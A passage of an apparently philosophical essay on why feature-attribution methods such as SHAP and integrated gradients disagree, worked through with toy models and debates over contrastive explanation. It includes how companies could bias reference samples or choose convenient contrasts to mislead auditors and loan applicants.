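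In the counterexample, $v_a$ is 1 for every set that contains $x_1$ and 0 for the others, so the repaired scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The repaired score of an irrelevant feature is always 0.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the repaired scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets and found that the rankings of the top features often had little in common. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for one on adult incomes, and 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. They take this as evidence that SHAP misleads people in practice. The results show that the two scores measure different things, but the difference counts as SHAP's error only if we already accept the logical standard.

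A pluralist can reply that the standard itself picks out a question, namely which features were enough to guarantee the output. Létoffé and colleagues come close to accepting this in their 2026 paper, where they write that explanations by feature selection answer a "Why?" question, while attributions measure relative importance. Guarantees also leave out things an interventionist would want to know. For a man who lifts well, the repaired score gives each feature ½ both in $f_{both}$, where he needs both features to be recommended, and in the model that recommends anyone who is male or a good lifter. If one feature were replaced, he would lose the recommendation in the first model but not in the second.

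The question also depends on a foil. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In the counterexample they require exact equality, so the foil is any output other than 1. If a user instead accepts differences of up to 0.5, fixing $x_2$ at 1 guarantees an acceptable output, since the only possibilities are 1 and 1.5. The irrelevant feature then becomes relevant, and the repaired scores are ½ and ½.

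Whether an ignored feature gets credit also depends on which cases we count as possible. Checking a guarantee over every possible input is slow for large models, so the 2025 software checks it over a sample, which may be the original dataset. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results are then accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. If we use the actual job applicants as the sample, everyone who lifts well is a man, so lifting well is enough to guarantee a recommendation from $f_{male}$. The repaired score then gives sex and lifting ½ each, as SHAP does. Lifting gets no credit only if we count a woman who lifts well among the possible cases, and the logical definition of relevance doesn't determine whether we should.

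## What stays in dispute when the contrast is fixed

Many of the disagreements so far arose because methods compared the same prediction with different things, and their answers no longer conflict once someone names the comparison. But two methods can explain the same output against the same baseline and still give different scores, so pluralism doesn't settle every dispute between correctly computed attributions.

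### Four lists of scores for one parcel

Suppose a courier's model estimates how much space a parcel will take up from its height $x_1$ and the width $x_2$ of its square base, both in metres:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

A parcel 1 metre high and 1 metre wide has a volume of 1 cubic metre. We want to know how much its height and width each contributed to that volume, compared with a baseline of (0,0), where height, width and volume are all zero.

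| Method | Height | Width | What it compares with the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | A parcel with no height but the same width, then one with no width but the same height |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 | Parcels of almost the same size |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | A parcel with no height and no width |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ | ⅔ | A parcel with no height and no width |

Occlusion changes one feature at a time. It compares (1,1) with (0,1) to score the height and with (1,0) to score the width, and the volume falls to zero each time. Both scores are correct for those comparisons.

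Gradient × input multiplies each slope at (1,1) by the feature's value. Both values are 1, so the scores equal the slopes, which are $x_2^2 = 1$ for height and $2x_1x_2 = 2$ for width. If the parcel were 1% shorter, its volume would fall by 1%, and if it were 1% narrower, by about 2%. The scores describe small changes like these. Width's score of 2 can't be the volume the parcel would lose if its width fell to zero, because the parcel's total volume is 1.

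So these two methods use other contrasts, as a pluralist would expect. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both compare (1,1) with (0,0), and both divide the same difference of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, as it did for $f_{both}$, because only the second one to arrive adds anything. Integrated gradients let both features grow together from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

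The two methods already share a contrast, so naming it can't reconcile these scores. The methods differ in their allocation rule, which determines how each divides a difference in output among the features that jointly produced it.

### Only the joint effect is in dispute

The rules have nothing to disagree about when a model is purely additive. For $x_1 + x_2^2$ at the same input and baseline, occlusion, the Shapley value and integrated gradients all give 1 and 1. Each feature adds the same amount whatever the other one is doing. (Gradient × input still gives 1 and 2, because it uses only the slope at the input.)

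Most models combine separate and joint effects. For $2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_1x_2^2$, the output at (1,1) is 6. The first feature alone adds 2 and the second alone adds 3. The remaining 1 appears only when both are present.

| Treatment of the joint effect | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Divide it equally (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Divide it by exponents (integrated gradients) | 2.33 | 3.67 | 6 |
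| Give all of it to each feature (occlusion) | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, proved that a few modest conditions determine this breakdown into separate and joint effects. One condition is that a group of features has no joint effect if one of its members makes no difference to the output. Once we have chosen the baseline, the size of the joint effect isn't a matter of convention, but we still have to choose how to divide it. The Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved. For a term $x_1^a x_2^b$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the first feature $a/(a+b)$ of the joint effect and the second $b/(a+b)$. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends this approach by rewriting fourteen methods as different ways of allocating such effects.

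Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think integrated gradients often divide joint effects more sensibly. In $x_1^{100}x_2$, for example, it seems crude to give both features equal credit when the calculation multiplies by $x_1$ a hundred times. Integrated gradients assign 100/101 of the credit to $x_1$.

This intuition is reasonable, but it depends on how the model's inputs are recorded. The courier could record the base of the parcel as one width, as a separate width and depth, or as an area, without changing the parcel or its volume.

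| How the model records the base | Shapley value: height, base | Integrated gradients: height, base |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth as two features | ⅓, ⅔ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| Width alone, since the base is square | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| Area | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The Shapley value changes when we split one feature into two, and integrated gradients change when we replace the width with its square. If there were a fact about how much of the volume is due to the base, it shouldn't depend on either choice.

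We could avoid the problem by reporting the joint effect without dividing it, saying that height and width contribute nothing separately and 1 together. This is accurate but quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A model with 10 features has 1,023 groups of one or more features, and each group might have its own effect, so people have reason to want 10 scores instead.

### Bricks, mortar and causal shares

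Biologists and philosophers had a similar argument about genes and environment long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that it is "conceptually impossible" to give each of several interacting causes a share of a single event. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man only lays bricks and the other only makes the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar tells us nothing about how much of the wall each man built. Similarly, we can't say how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes and how many to his environment.

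Researchers had tried to avoid this problem with the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a population among its sources. Lewontin objected that this method addresses a different question and that its results depend on the population. Suppose a seedling grows by 1 centimetre if it gets both water and fertilizer, and otherwise not at all. In one field, 90% of seedlings get water and 50% get fertilizer, independently of each other. Fertilizer then accounts for 82% of the variation in growth, water for 9%, and their interaction for the other 9%. In a field where 50% get water and 90% get fertilizer, the figures for water and fertilizer are reversed, although the seedlings respond to both in the same way.

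Marginal attributions depend on their reference population in much the same way. Using a single baseline removes that dependence, but Lewontin's point about bricks and mortar still applies.

Lewontin allowed an exception for causes whose effects add up. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, dating from 1988) gives an example from physics. We can sensibly ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because separate laws give the force each one produces. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 units and electricity alone by 2 in the same direction, the total is 5 and the shares are 3 and 2. The parcel's volume can't be divided this way, because a parcel with only a height or only a width would have no volume.

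Defenders of measures of causal strength reply that we can still measure how much difference each cause made. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) agrees that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool, but defends another measure that also applies to single cases. It compares the actual effect with what the effect would have been if the cause had been at some baseline level and everything else had stayed the same. *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott 2008) develops the criticism and the alternative further.

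For the parcel, this measure gives the height and the width a strength of 1 each, as occlusion does. So we can say exactly how much difference the width made, as long as we don't expect the strengths of different causes to sum to the total. Lewontin's argument therefore applies to dividing an effect into shares, but not to causal strength in general.

Neven Sesardic had defended the use of heritability estimates, which measure how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) gives a more pluralist diagnosis of Sesardic's dispute with Lewontin, tracing it to different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. This may well explain why they disagree about populations, but it doesn't provide a way to assign a share to the mortar.

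When two attributions disagree, one may be wrong, or both may be right because they answer different questions. Lewontin's argument suggests a third possibility, that the question they are meant to answer has no answer yet. For example, "What share of the volume is due to the width?" has no answer until someone chooses a rule for dividing up the volume.

A pluralist might object that each rule corresponds to a question. For integrated gradients, the question is how much volume the widening would add if the parcel grew from nothing while keeping its shape. That would be a good question about something that grew this way, such as a crystal. But the model only calculates the volume at (1,1), and neither the parcel nor the calculation gives a reason to prefer steady growth to adding the height first. One could treat the choice of rule as part of van Fraassen's relevance relation, but if context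 can select any rule at all, it is hard to see how any division could be mistaken.

### What the axioms settle

The usual reply is that an allocation rule needn't be arbitrary, because we can derive it from axioms that any reasonable attribution should meet. Four axioms are standard, and two of them have already come up. Dummy gives a feature that the model ignores a score of zero, and efficiency is what Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness. Linearity requires that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features if the model treats them interchangeably and they have the same values in both the input and the baseline.

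With a single baseline, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy all four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many other methods do too when features can take a continuous range of values. The uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value doesn't rule these methods out, because it covers only players who are either present or absent, and a feature such as width can take values in between, such as half a metre.

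Their explanation of how the two rules are related lets us construct some of these methods. Divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of the steps that belong to each feature. For the parcel, the share of the height is then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{2m+1}{6m}$$

With one step ($m = 1$), the share is ½, the ordinary Shapley value. It falls to about 0.42 with two steps and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches ⅓, the score from integrated gradients, as $m$ grows. Every value of $m$ gives a method that satisfies the four axioms.

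Even before anyone chooses a rule, the axioms exclude many ways of dividing the credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds the condition that no feature gets a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the output. Together with dummy, efficiency and linearity, this condition allows only averages over paths that lead from the baseline to the input without turning back. If we also require symmetry, every such average gives the parcel's height between ⅓ and ½. So as long as the model takes the width as its input, any method that meets these conditions gives the height no more credit than the width.

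Singling out one rule requires stronger axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi first require that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the scores, and both rules satisfy this condition. The condition doesn't cover replacing a width with an area, so integrated gradients can satisfy it and still give different scores in the last row of the parcel table. Sundararajan and Najmi then show that the choice between the rules depends on which of two further axioms we accept.

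*Demand monotonicity* selects the Shapley value. It requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising that feature never lowers the feature's score. Integrated gradients violate this for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ because they give all the credit to the smaller input. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 3 while $x_2$ stays at 2, the integrated gradients score of $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0, whereas its Shapley value rises from ½ to 1.

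*Proportionality* selects integrated gradients. It requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5,1), the output is 216. Integrated gradients divide it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

Both axioms are attractive in the examples that motivate them. Proportionality makes sense if two people invest $5 and $1 in a fund whose return depends only on the total. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more natural for sharing money than for explaining a model, where the features may be as different as age and income. They also report errors in earlier uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients, including Sundararajan and Najmi's, and supply corrected versions with additional conditions. They still think a single best method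 is unlikely to exist, and suggest that each axiom indicates where a particular method is suitable.

These theorems seem to settle which rule someone who cares about proportionality should use, but not whether proportionality is true of contributions. Both rules come from the economics of sharing costs, where people have to divide a bill in full and can argue about which division is fair. An explanation doesn't have to divide anything in full. Sundararajan and Najmi describe efficiency as partly a matter of how we frame the attribution problem, and Northcott's measure of causal strength doesn't require it.

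Agreeing on a rule does not settle the earlier choice of what replaces absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi favour a single baseline, partly because conditional attributions can be very sensitive to the data. Suppose no one else in a dataset has exactly the same income, age or blood pressure as the person whose prediction we want to explain. As soon as we condition on one of these features, only that person is left, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score, no matter how the model works. In their diabetes example, the model used only 3 of 10 features, but a tiny amount of noise in the data would have given all 10 equal credit.

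### Additive scores and the questions people ask

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question whether linearity is desirable. The corresponding axiom in game theory says that a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's values in each. They quote a textbook's description of this axiom as "mathematically convenient" but less innocent than the others, since it isn't clear what adding two games means.

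Kumar and colleagues show what could happen without the additivity axiom. One alternative rule gives each feature that never interacts with the others its own effect, and divides the rest equally among the remaining features. A variant that divided everything equally among the features with any effect would be useless for a linear model, because it would hide the difference between a large coefficient and a small one. They argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for some models that aren't additive.

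Their example is a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero until every feature is present, so each gets the same score, $f(x)/d$. For two features with values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each scores ½. Yet raising the first feature by 1 would increase the output by only 0.1, while raising the second by 1 would increase it by 10. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give ½ and ½, so switching to that method wouldn't help someone decide which feature to change.

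The scores can also depend on whether we include a duplicate feature. Suppose that features A and B are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the model returns their product, and both are 1 in the case we want to explain. A conditional attribution gives each of them ½. If we also include a feature C that always equals B, A gets ⅔ and B and C get ⅙ each. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model's fairness because only one of them had included C.

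They also object that people don't want credit spread over everything that played a part. They take an example from Tim Miller, who credits the point to Lipton. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People explaining the long wings prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is.

This objection is weaker than the others. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives ⅔ to the temperature and ⅙ to each mutation, which is the order people would expect. For a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get ½ each. But if we compare that beetle with an otherwise identical one that grew up at a normal temperature, the temperature gets all the credit, so naming a better contrast does solve the problem in this case.

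The complaint that practitioners want to know something else entirely is harder to answer. Kumar and colleagues say practitioners ask whether a feature contains a data-processing error, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, or whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. A feature's share of one prediction might prompt someone to investigate, but it doesn't directly answer any of these questions. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

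### Regions where the methods agree

If joint effects cause the disagreement, we can also look for parts of the data where there are hardly any. Herbinger and colleagues aim to do this with their GRANITE framework. They prove that when two methods replace absent features in the same way, any difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions. For a joint effect of size $J$ between two features, a method that adds a feature on its own gives it none of $J$, the Shapley value gives it $J/2$, and a method that removes it from the complete input gives it all of $J$. Dependence between features accounts for the difference between marginal and conditional attributions, as in the hiring example.

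In the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, the score of $x_1$ was 0 or 3 depending on the method. GRANITE separates the cases where $x_2$ is 1 from those where it is −1. When $x_2$ is 1, the product term is $3x_1$, so both methods give $x_1$ a score of 3 when $x_1$ is 1.

For real data, GRANITE builds a decision tree. At each branch it picks the split that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen methods. Each region must contain at least 20 cases. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models of hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on new data, averaged over five runs. Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions.

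| Source of disagreement | Model | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Interactions | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Dependence | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Dependence | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Dependence | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

These are large reductions for so few regions, and some of the regions are easy to interpret. One important split separated working days, when rentals peak in the rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. A single score for the hour of the day has to mix these patterns, and the methods mix them differently.

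This is good evidence that interactions and dependence account for the disagreement, but the agreed scores are answers to narrower questions. GRANITE compares each case only with others in the same region. If we considered only parcels 1 metre wide, for example, the model would reduce to $f = x_1$, and every baseline method would give the height all the credit. The width would get none because the comparison holds it fixed, which wouldn't show that it contributed nothing to the parcel's volume.

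Narrowing the range of both features has a similar effect. If the parcel is compared with one that is 0.9 metres high and 0.9 metres wide, the volumes differ by 0.271 cubic metres, of which only 0.019 is a joint effect. The Shapley value gives 0.0905 to the height and 0.1805 to the width, while integrated gradients give 0.0903 and 0.1807. The two rules almost agree because the joint effect they divide is so small.

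Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Smooth effects like the parcel's volume may need many small regions, which makes the result harder to understand. Someone who wants to compare the parcel with no parcel still has to divide a whole cubic metre among its dimensions.

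## Who may choose the contrast and what limits the choice

When a rejected borrower asks for an explanation, the bank usually chooses the baseline rather than the borrower, often by accepting its software's default settings. If disagreeing attributions can all be correct answers to different questions, the bank could look for the question with the most convenient answer. Philosophers raised a more extreme version of this worry about van Fraassen's theory, which lets context determine both the contrast class and the relevance relation.

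### When anything can explain anything

Most theories of explanation assume that claims can be true, accurate and well supported without explaining anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argued that van Fraassen can't distinguish such claims from explanations because he doesn't limit which relations can count as relevance.

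Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, restates the argument with a simple recipe. Take any two truths, such as "Paris is in France" and "Adam ate the apple". Let the contrast class contain only Adam's eating the apple and his not eating it. Then define a relevance relation that holds between the fact about Paris and Adam's eating the apple, and between nothing else. In symbols, for truths $A$ and $B$, the question has the topic $B$ and

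$$X = \{B, \neg B\}, \qquad R = \{\langle A, \langle B, X\rangle\rangle\}$$

We know that Adam ate the apple, and nothing we know rules out an answer, so the question arises by van Fraassen's standards. Its only answer is "because Paris is in France". The same construction works for any other pair of truths, so by these standards any truth can explain any other.

Kitcher and Salmon also give a less artificial example, in which someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions could then count as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the question, because modern science recognises no such influence.

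Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen would reject it too. He limits explanatory factors to those that accepted science counts as relevant, and lets context choose only among them. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context. But Kitcher and Salmon had argued that if van Fraassen restricts relevance, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observable facts, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that accepted theories are the only guide to what is objectively relevant, even for people who don't share van Fraassen's empiricism.

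Both sides agree that relevance needs a restriction, and attribution pluralism needs one too. Without it, we could apply Kitcher's recipe to any list of scores by defining "relevant to degree 0.7" as whatever the list gives a 0.7. For a model, a restriction is easy to find, because we can run the model and see what its output depends on. Changing an applicant's lifting ability never changes the output of $f_{male}$. If a feature counts as relevant only when changing it can change the output, lifting gets a score of 0 whatever references we choose.

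This still leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose we allow only marginal Shapley attributions, and want to explain why $f_{both}$ recommended a man who lifts well. If the references are women who lift well, men who don't and men who do, with the weights $a$, $b$ and $1-a-b$, the attribution (male, lifting) is

$$a\,(1,0) + b\,(0,1) + (1-a-b)\,(0,0) = (a,b)$$

Every pair of non-negative scores that sum to at most 1 is therefore a correct attribution for some choice of references. Someone who wants to report 0.7 for "male" and 0.2 for lifting can get it with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. Restricting the references narrows the options:

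| Permitted references | Score for "male" | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Any possible inputs, with any weights | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, if the two sum to at most 1 |
| Actual applicants, with any weights | 0 to ½ | At least the score for "male", if the two sum to at most 1 |
| Applicants the model rejected, with any weights | 0 to ½ | 1 minus the score for "male" |
| All applicants the model rejected, with equal weights | 0.1 | 0.9 |

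So even with a sensible relevance relation, whoever picks the references can largely pick the scores.

### Explaining real disagreements

An interventionist can answer Kitcher and Salmon by counting only causes as relevant. Jansson (2014) argues in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement* that such theories then have trouble making sense of real disputes about what explains what.

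Jansson's example is the reception of Newton's theory of gravity. Leibniz denied that the theory explained the planets' motions, because it seemed to require bodies to act on one another at a distance. Newton admitted that he didn't know the cause of gravity, but on Jansson's reading he still thought his laws explained the motions. Newton's position seems reasonable, but it makes little sense on Woodward's theory, where an explanation has to show what would happen under interventions. Deciding what counts as an intervention requires some knowledge of the causes, so someone who is unsure about the causes should be just as unsure about the explanation.

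A simple reply is that Newton's laws provided a non-causal explanation. Jansson objects that this undermines a main reason to accept a causal theory. We can use the laws to calculate the Sun's mass from the Earth's orbit, but the orbit doesn't explain why the Sun has that mass. A causal theory can say this is because the orbit doesn't cause the mass. If laws can explain without causes, that answer no longer works.

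Uncertainty about causes is less of a problem for attributions, since we know that a model's inputs determine its output. But if interventionists accepted evidence as a kind of explanation in order to allow SHAP's score for lifting in $f_{male}$, they would again be unable to say why a falling barometer doesn't explain a storm.

Pluralists have the opposite problem, because they can dismiss disputes too easily. Leibniz and Newton disagreed about whether a particular theory explained particular motions, and it would be odd to tell them they were just asking different questions. Two auditors who disagree about how much a model relies on sex may also have a real dispute. A pluralist can say that they agree about the result of every comparison but disagree about which one an audit for discrimination should use. That is plausible, but it means the auditors have to argue about what the audit is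 for, because running the model won't settle the matter.

### A sample chosen to hide a feature

The choice becomes dangerous when the company under audit makes it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical auditor who has found that a model gives, for example, men better results on average than women. The company says the model doesn't rely on sex and that the gap comes from legitimate features that differ between men and women. The auditor checks this by comparing women with men and averaging the marginal attributions. The averages sum to the gap in average output, and the score for sex shows how much of the gap comes from the model's direct use of it.

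For privacy reasons, the company provides only a sample of people from each group. The auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone and tests whether the outputs in the samples look like those in the full groups. The company leaves the model unchanged and manipulates only the reference sample, choosing people so that the sensitive feature, which the model is not supposed to use, gets a small score.

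Laberge and colleagues ran 46 of these attacks with samples of 200 people. They used models trained on four datasets:

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Median reduction in its score |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | About 90% |
| Bank marketing | Age | About 90% |
| Adult incomes | Sex | About 50% |
| Crime in American communities | Share of white residents | About 50% |

The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection. In one example with the income data, sex had the most negative score before the attack and ranked sixth afterwards.

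These effects are large. Suppose women's average score is 20 points below men's, and the model's use of sex accounts for 12 of those points. If the attribution to sex fell by 90%, sex would seem to account for only 1.2 points. Since the attributions must still add up to roughly the same gap, the other 10.8 points would move to features that might be acceptable grounds for a decision.

The results apply to marginal attributions, to one sensitive feature at a time, and to an auditor who checks only outputs. The hiring model $f_{both}$ shows why checking outputs isn't enough. It outputs 0 for everyone it rejects, so any sample of rejected applicants will pass the auditor's check. "Male" scores 0.1 against the complete group of rejected applicants, but 0 against a sample without any women. An auditor who knew that a fifth of the rejected applicants were women would expect about 40 women in a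 sample of 200 and notice that they were missing. Laberge and colleagues' auditor couldn't check the other features this way, because the company kept them private.

The manipulated attribution is correct for the 200 people in the company's sample, since anyone who runs SHAP on that sample will get the scores that the company reported. But the auditor asked about the whole group, and the attribution is wrong as an answer to that question. The company also misrepresents how it chose the sample. A pluralist can therefore condemn the result without giving up pluralism. The usual confidence interval wouldn't reveal the error, because it assumes that the references are a random sample.

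### True explanations that hide the main reason

Companies can also mislead people with a counterfactual statement that is true but hides the main reason for a decision. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) discuss recourse explanations, which tell people what they could feasibly do to get a different decision. They compare choosing among these explanations to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only the one with a statistically significant result. They think explanations should aim at understanding instead.

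Suppose a bank's model starts with an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts 10 points if she lives in a certain postcode, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. A woman from that postcode earns $45,000, so she scores 35 and the bank rejects her. The bank could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she had earned $5,000 more, or that it would have approved her at her current income if she had lived elsewhere. If it mentions only her income, she may never find out that her postcode mattered.

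Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reserve the term "explanation hacking" for counterfactual explanations, but the bank could do the same with attributions. Suppose it compares her with two people who each scored 45:

| Reference | Income's score | Postcode's score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in her postcode who earns $55,000 | −10 | 0 |
| Someone elsewhere who earns $45,000 | 0 | −10 |

Both attributions correctly explain why she scored 35 rather than 45. Even with the foil fixed at a score of 45, the bank can still choose the reference that hides her postcode's contribution.

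This case differs from the biased sample because nothing the bank says is false. An interventionist can still call the explanation shallow, because it answers only one what-if question. A shallow explanation isn't necessarily dishonest, but this one is, because the bank chose it to keep her from learning about the postcode.

### The recipient's foil and comparable cases

Comparing the borrower with all applicants doesn't explain why the bank rejected her rather than approving her. This limit follows from the contrastive theory and applies whether or not the bank is trying to mislead her.

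The theory is less helpful when the foil is unclear. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) criticises research on explainable AI for often asking why a model classified an image as A without a foil in mind. A contrastive theory can show that such a request is ambiguous, but not who should resolve it. The bank is acting dishonestly if it notices the ambiguity and quietly picks the reading that suits it.

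Another proposal is to compare people only with similar people. Merrick and Taly connected their choice of references to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986. According to the theory, an event brings its own alternatives to mind, and people find it surprising when it differs from the alternatives that seem normal. For example, someone who crashes after taking an unusual route home is likely to wonder what would have happened on the usual one.

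Norm theory can help predict which foil a person has in mind. But it describes how people think, and what seems normal to them can be unfair. At a company that has always paid women less, a woman's low salary may seem normal compared with other women's.

Lipton's Difference Condition offers a better reason to prefer similar cases. The fewer differences between two cases, the easier it is to tell which difference explains the outcome. But the condition doesn't determine which features should match. Suppose a model sets salaries at $30,000 plus $10,000 for each job grade, and adds $5,000 for men. A woman at grade 2 would then earn $50,000.

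| Reference | Reference's salary | Grade's score | Sex's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man at grade 2 | $55,000 | 0 | −5 |
| A woman at grade 4 | $70,000 | −20 | 0 |

Each reference differs from her in only one feature, so the references are equally good by this standard. But any feature she shares with the reference gets an attribution of 0. Deciding who counts as comparable therefore also determines which features can't get any credit. Matching people by sex defeats the purpose of an audit of sex discrimination, even though the resulting attribution is correct.

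### Letting the recipient's goals choose the baseline

Matching can also be useful. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) gives the example of patients with diabetes who want to know what they can do about a poor prognosis. Comparing them with older men, a group at higher risk, brings the scores for age and sex close to zero and draws attention to body mass index and blood pressure. The same method could hide discrimination in the salary model, but it is reasonable here because the patients want to know what they can change, and they can't change their age or sex.

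Watson thinks that some explanations are better than others, but that the best one depends on who is asking and why. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, and either more education or more savings would improve their scores, with both options taking the same amount of time and money. If one applicant wants to go back to school and the other would rather save, they should get different explanations, even though the model gives them the same score.

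Watson assigns a value to each outcome of each action the recipient might take, and a probability to each hypothesis about the model. The best references are those whose attribution gives the recipient's best action the highest expected value. Watson calls this requirement rationality and proves that only one kind of attribution satisfies both it and the four standard Shapley axioms.

In one application, Watson used an approximate copy of the COMPAS algorithm to examine 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk of violence, 94% of whom were African American. Watson compared them with 356 defendants who were at most 33 years old and had at least one prior offence, but were in the bottom half for predicted risk. With marginal attributions, race made a significantly bigger difference between Black and white defendants in this comparison than in one with the whole dataset. Using the whole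 dataset would have understated the pattern that a young high-risk defendant had reason to ask about.

The way Watson selects the references is less convincing. Watson imagines a defendant who is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 if the algorithm is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. If the defendant thinks the probability of bias is $p$, the expected value of suing is

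$$5p - (1-p) = 6p - 1$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 2, and at $p = 0.7$ it is 3.2. Watson's procedure calculates an attribution for each candidate set of references and keeps the attribution with the highest expected value, which here is the one that most convinces the defendant that the algorithm is biased, whether or not it is. The defendant would select references by their results, much as the company did with its auditor.

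We should use the recipient's goals to choose the question, but not to choose among the answers. For example, a defendant can decide to compare high-risk defendants with similar people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and then accept whatever the comparison shows. The contrastive theory permits this choice but doesn't require it. Whether the defendant's goals should take priority over those of the court or the software company is a question of fairness that we can't answer with a theory of explanation.

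### From a question to a method

Giving recipients the choice helps them only if they can express it. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that people have questions in ordinary language, while most explanation tools require someone to select a technique. They describe a person's uncertainty, $\omega$, in terms of the model's input, its output and what the person doesn't understand about them. Only some techniques, $E^*(\omega)$, can resolve that uncertainty. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique $\hat{e}$ isn't one of them:

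$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega)$$

Neither users nor developers can be sure of choosing the right contrast, because users may not know what the attribution techniques do and developers may not know what users want to find out.

Earlier researchers tried to bridge this gap by collecting users' questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020) presents a bank of such questions and argues that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the question. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) matches types of question with techniques, suggesting feature importance for "why" and counterfactuals for "how to be that". This helps, but it is too coarse to resolve disagreements between attributions, because SHAP, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients would all come under "why" and the borrower would still have no baseline.

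Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to interpret the person's question and pass it to a suitable technique. As an example, they designed a system for medical images that chooses among four techniques and could also ask follow-up questions about the person's goal. They did not test it with users, and they suggest comparing it with an interface that offers people the techniques directly.

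Such a system could ask the borrower whether she wants to know why she wasn't approved or why her score was below average. But it would also take over the choice of contrast, and the bank would probably run the system. If it turned every "why was I rejected?" into a comparison within the same postcode, it would be easy to use but would hide the same fact as before. The system should at least show the borrower how it interpreted her question and let her correct the interpretation.

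### Rules for honest reporting

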